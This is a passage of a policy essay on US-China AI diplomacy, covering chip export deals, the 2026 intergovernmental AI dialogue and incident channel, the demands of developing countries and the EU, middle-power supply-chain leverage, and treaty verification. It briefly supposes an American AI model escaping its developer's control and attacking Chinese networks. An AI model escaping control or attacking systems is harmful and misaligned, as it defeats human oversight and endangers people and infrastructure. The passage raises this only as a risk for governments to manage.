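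Selling China older chips while keeping the newest resembles Stafford and Trager's model, in which the leader hands over older discoveries and so keeps its lead constant. But in the model, the follower stops its own research in return. Trump has not publicly asked China to do that, so the United States would earn money from the chips without getting any restraint from China.

A follower would also have to consider how long its access would last. In June 2026 an American order cut foreign nationals off from Fable 5, one of Anthropic's models. Even a short interruption like that would worry a government that had given up its own development in exchange for access, because it would have no model of its own and its hospitals or banks might by then depend on the foreign one. Chips on its own territory would be safer to accept in return.

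### What China wants

Xi said in Shenzhen that China and the US should guard against the risks of AI and keep it under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). China has used similar language since October 2023, when it published its Global AI Governance Initiative. There it also claims an equal right for every country to develop and use AI, and opposes "exclusive groups" that obstruct others.

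Beijing's specific complaints are about limits on China. Its foreign and commerce ministries both objected when Washington restricted remote access to advanced chips on 16 November, three days before the summit. The commerce ministry also threatened countermeasures. On 1 December it said that Washington's rules on overseas computing power and advanced semiconductors were meant to suppress Chinese AI, according to 蕭 in *商務部：美「商業風險提示」顛倒黑白 對中國法規污蔑抹黑*.

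These demands would ease restrictions on China without restraining the United States, which is ahead. China may avoid asking for an American cap because Washington would then ask for a Chinese one. It may also think it can catch up.

It is unclear how much restraint China would accept in exchange for looser export controls. Bessent said that China had ordered few H200s because it was building its own chip industry, which he thought was probably many years behind. If Beijing has decided not to depend on American suppliers, an offer of more H200s would do little to persuade it. But Chinese companies clearly value the newest chips, given the strong reaction to the rule on remote access. A useful offer would therefore have to include the hardware that Washington least wants to sell.

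Dario Amodei's essay of September 2026 is an even less promising basis for a deal with Beijing. He called for slowing development while keeping democracies in the lead. Beijing had already rejected the second condition in 2023 by claiming an equal right to develop AI. For Beijing, the proposal would mean accepting second place and trusting the leading country to decide when the danger had passed.

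China also makes offers to countries further behind in AI. In July 2025 it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably with headquarters in Shanghai. A year later it formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly developing ones, according to Chinese state media and commentators cited by Asia Times (2026). Chinese developers also publish many of their models' weights. None of this requires the recipients to give anything up.

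This competition weakens any attempt to trade technology for restraint. Kenya or Indonesia has no reason to promise Washington that it will forgo advanced AI development in exchange for models that China gives away. Coe and Vaynman saw the same problem among the nuclear superpowers, which had to enforce restraint jointly.

### What the US-China dialogue has produced

Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to hold government talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The two countries had held no such talks for more than two years. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026), Xiao, deputy director of a security studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, calls that gap remarkable given how fast the technology was moving.

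The first session took place in September as part of a round of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng chaired it. Both also handle tariffs, so AI and trade concessions could easily end up in the same bargain. Quartz (2026) reported beforehand that China wanted technical rather than political talks. That would be a change from 2024, when China sent diplomats, according to McGuire.

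On 25 September the US and Chinese governments announced that they would continue their dialogue and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. The two official statements, quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are almost identical, and the main commitment in each is to "exchange views on risks and benefits". The White House said the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but the Chinese text still uses "AI".

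In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had said who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after a warning.

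If an American model escaped its developer's control and began attacking Chinese networks, a quick message through a warning channel might keep Beijing from treating the attack as an act of war. But Washington would have to admit that an American company had lost control of its model. Without a definition of a serious incident, Washington could stay silent and claim that no report was required.

The Shenzhen meeting also produced an understanding about military AI. Bessent said both presidents wanted a human involved in any military decision made with AI and in the launch of any major operation. VOA reports that neither government put this in a written statement. Centrum.cz's Czech report *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* says China's account of the meeting mentions human control in general but no limits on military systems. It adds that nobody has explained whether a commander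 would have to approve each strike or could approve a whole operation at once.

If the understanding holds, it is reciprocal, since both leaders would give up the same thing. It is broader than the 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons but less definite. Neither country has given up an existing system because of it, and on 30 September the Pentagon had announced plans for a new Autonomous Warfare Command.

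The next session was due on 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, and Trump and Xi were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December. In the Caixin column *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), Gilad Abiri proposes that the two governments next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. Requiring the same tests in both countries would be a modest reciprocal limit. It would be easier to agree on than a compute threshold because both governments already say they care about testing.

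The dialogue's original purpose was closer to non-proliferation. In May, Bessent spoke of a "protocol" to "make sure nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models", as quoted in Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026). This would burden China more than the United States, even though the burden looks equal. Publishing weights is one of the main ways Chinese developers win users abroad, and anyone can download published weights, including terrorists. American companies already keep most of their best models closed. Beijing could reasonably ask for something in return, most obviously more chips.

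### What other governments ask for

The BRICS countries issued a joint statement on AI governance at their Rio de Janeiro summit in July 2025. The group includes Brazil, India, South Africa and several other developing countries, as well as Russia and China. Its leaders wanted the United Nations at the centre of AI governance, respect for each country's own rules, fairer access to technology, and payment for people whose work developers use. They did not ask for a limit on AI training. China's membership may help explain this, but Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, also spoke mainly about the concentration of AI, warning that it must not become the privilege of a few countries.

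At a summit in Kigali in April 2025, African governments proposed a $60 billion fund for computing power, data, skills and companies on the continent, and said that Africa should speak with a common voice in international negotiations. In a series of regional declarations, Latin American ministers have asked for training and infrastructure. Chile has led work on Latam-GPT, an open model for the region.

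India hosted an AI summit in February 2026, the first in the current series held in a developing country. Nearly ninety countries and international organisations, including the United States and China, endorsed its voluntary declaration, which concentrates on spreading the benefits of AI through wider access to computing power, models and skills. India asked for a larger share of the technology rather than restraint from the leaders in AI. This may be surprising given its history with the nuclear treaty, but it makes sense for a country that hopes to become a leading developer itself.

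At the UN, developing countries have gained a place in the discussion but no power over the outcome. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of forty experts and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which is open to every country and has its first session planned for Geneva in July 2026. The panel's reports cannot prescribe policy, and neither body covers military AI. The United States has rejected any central control of AI by international bodies. In February 2026 the Assembly approved the panel's members by 117 votes to two, with the United States and Paraguay against.

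| Who | Limit on the leaders | Technology or money | Say in the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| BRICS, July 2025 | None on development | Fairer access, open-source tools | UN at the centre |
| African governments, April 2025 | None on development | $60 billion fund | A common African voice |
| Latin American governments | On autonomous weapons | Skills, infrastructure, regional models | Regional cooperation |
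| India's summit, February 2026 | None on development | Shared access to computing and models | Wider participation |
| European Union | Safety duties for large models sold in Europe | Large data centres of its own | Writes its own law |

Governments rarely demand limits on the leaders' AI development, at least in the main official texts, but many have sought limits on weapons. In February 2023 more than thirty Latin American and Caribbean governments, meeting in Costa Rica, called for a binding treaty on weapons that select and attack targets without a human decision. In November 2025, 156 states backed further work towards such rules in a General Assembly committee, while five, including the United States and Russia, voted against. These followers are asking for a fully reciprocal limit, because the rules would bind the countries most likely to build the weapons.

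India voted against the first resolution of this kind, in 2023. It has a large defence industry and powerful neighbours, and it probably expects to want autonomous weapons. Most of the resolution's supporters in Latin America and the Caribbean expect only to have such weapons used against them. A state that might still acquire a capability generally has reason to keep that option open, while one that never will has strong reason to ask for a ban.

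A government that sees AI mainly as a source of growth wants more of it, including more powerful models from California or Hangzhou. This may also explain the silence on training limits. If that government came to see the same models as a threat to its survival, its demands would presumably change. Hardly anyone has yet asked followers to give anything up, either, so the record from 2025 and 2026 is weak evidence that they would accept non-proliferation without limits on the leaders.

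The European Union has gone furthest in regulating the leaders' models. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses a systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm across the European market. The developer of such a model must test it, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the weights from theft. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine companies up to 3 percent of their worldwide turnover and, in serious cases, take a model off the European market.

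These duties cover American, Chinese and French companies alike. But they apply only once a model is sold in Europe, so OpenAI could avoid them by training a far larger model and using it only in the United States. Military systems are also exempt. To catch up in AI, the EU plans several data centres with around 100,000 advanced chips each. Most of those chips will have to come from American companies that it is trying to regulate.

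### What followers could withhold

In January 2026 Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, urged middle powers to work together on AI so that they would not have to choose "between hegemons and hyperscalers" (the giant cloud companies). Some middle powers have things that the leaders in AI need.

| What they supply | Main suppliers | How soon a cut-off would hurt | What Washington could do |
|---|---|---|---|
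| Machines that print the most advanced chips | Netherlands, with German optics | Slowly, unless ASML also stopped servicing machines in use | Block American parts, including much of the light source |
| Fabrication of the chips | Taiwan | Within months | Threaten arms sales and protection |
| High-bandwidth memory | South Korea | Within months | Buy from Micron; threaten the alliance |
| Power and sites for data centres | Gulf states, among others | Over years | Build elsewhere |
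| Customers | European Union, India | Quickly, through lost revenue | Impose tariffs |

High-bandwidth memory is a good example. It is made of stacked chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data quickly enough to keep it from sitting idle. SK Hynix and Samsung, both South Korean, make most of it. The only other major supplier is Micron, an American company that makes much of its own in Taiwan and Japan.

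The world's stock of AI chips is growing so fast that a supplier can do more damage by withholding supplies than it could in a mature industry. Nvidia's expected output for 2026 alone exceeds the world's entire stock in May, so a year without new memory would deprive American companies of roughly that much computing power. They would still have the chips they owned, so a government that believed it was weeks from superintelligence might not care, but over two or three years the loss would be very serious.

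The suppliers would suffer too. Memory for AI has become one of South Korea's most valuable exports, and Taiwan's security depends on American support. The Dutch have already faced retaliation. In September 2025 their government took control of major decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker based in the Netherlands. China blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese plant, European carmakers warned of shortages, and the Dutch government suspended its order after seven weeks. Nexperia makes cheap, simple chips, but a leader with enough influence over the rest of a supply chain could respond in the same way to a dispute about ASML.

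This kind of leverage works better for getting a share of AI than for stopping it. In November 2025, for example, Washington approved sales of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips each to state-backed companies in Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which were offering capital, land and cheap power. Both sides expected to profit. Washington would gain nothing comparable by agreeing to a Dutch demand that American developers stop training.

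Forethought proposes that middle powers help the United States in return for guarantees. South Korea, for example, might promise an uninterrupted supply of memory chips and support for export controls. In return, it might ask for a guaranteed share of computing power and a promise that the United States won't use superintelligence to coerce it. Washington would find this much easier to accept than a cap.

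The guarantee is hard to make last. The leader needs memory and machines most while it is building up, and less once it can make its own, so a promise of future access would be worth least when South Korea most needed it. The Fable 5 order supports this concern. Chips located in South Korea or shares in the companies would be better than a promise. Regular deliveries in both directions would be better still, because South Korea could stop its deliveries if the American ones stopped. None of these arrangements would protect South Korea from a model that escaped human control, which is the main reason the middle-power coalition described earlier wants a halt instead.

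### The case against a deal with Beijing

McGuire and other sceptics argue that China would sign an agreement and then break it, and they have some evidence. In September 2015 Xi and President Obama agreed that neither government would steal commercial secrets through hacking. American security companies saw fewer Chinese attacks, though the decline had begun before the agreement, and by 2018 American officials said China was breaking its promise. In a trade deal signed in January 2020, China agreed to buy an extra $200 billion of American exports over two years. Its total purchases came to less than 60 percent of what it had promised, although the pandemic explains part of the shortfall.

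The most alarming precedent is the Soviet Union's breach of the Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975. The Soviet Union joined the treaty but secretly expanded its germ weapons programme into the largest in history. Western governments complied and had no reliable way to detect the breach. If one AI power cheated like this while the other complied, the cheat could gain a permanent advantage.

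None of these agreements had inspectors. They are good reasons to refuse an unverified promise, but weak evidence about a treaty that put inspectors in data centres. Even with monitoring, countries can dispute whether a violation happened. In February 2026 an American official accused China of conducting a secret nuclear test in June 2020. China denied it, and the organisation that runs the test ban's monitoring network said it had detected nothing with the characteristics of a test. The network is meant to detect explosions of 500 tonnes or more, so it might have missed a much smaller one. The worst disputes over an AI limit would probably also be about violations just below what inspectors could prove.

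Cheating would also be easier for the United States in one respect, because it has more computing power among which to hide a training run. A secret run the size of Grok 4's would occupy 100,000 H100s for about four months, or about 5 percent of the computing power China had at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's country shares imply that the United States has about seven times as much, so the same run would occupy only about 0.7 percent of its total and be much easier to hide among ordinary work. But American engineers talk to journalists, companies have shareholders, and Congress can call witnesses, so a violation might require more people to keep quiet in the United States than in China.

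Other opponents think even a well-policed deal would sacrifice too much. Trump points to the trillions of dollars at stake. Bessent's argument is about security: if the best defence against hostile AI is better AI, slowing down leaves the country less safe even if China slows down too. That is reasonable for criminals using today's Chinese models, but not for a system its own developer can't control, because a more advanced model adds to that danger.

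Xiao responds to the distrust by arguing that practical cooperation should exist alongside competition. Bessent has in effect accepted this for military decisions, which he said had "nothing to do with competition". The approach works for warnings and testing methods because a country that is cheated loses little. It can't extend to a training limit, because each side would be giving up what it is competing for.

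China has its own evidence that American promises may not last. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 and the Iran nuclear deal in 2018, and it changed its policy on China's access to chips four times between April 2025 and November 2026. A Chinese official could conclude that even an honest American president can't guarantee that the next one will keep a promise.
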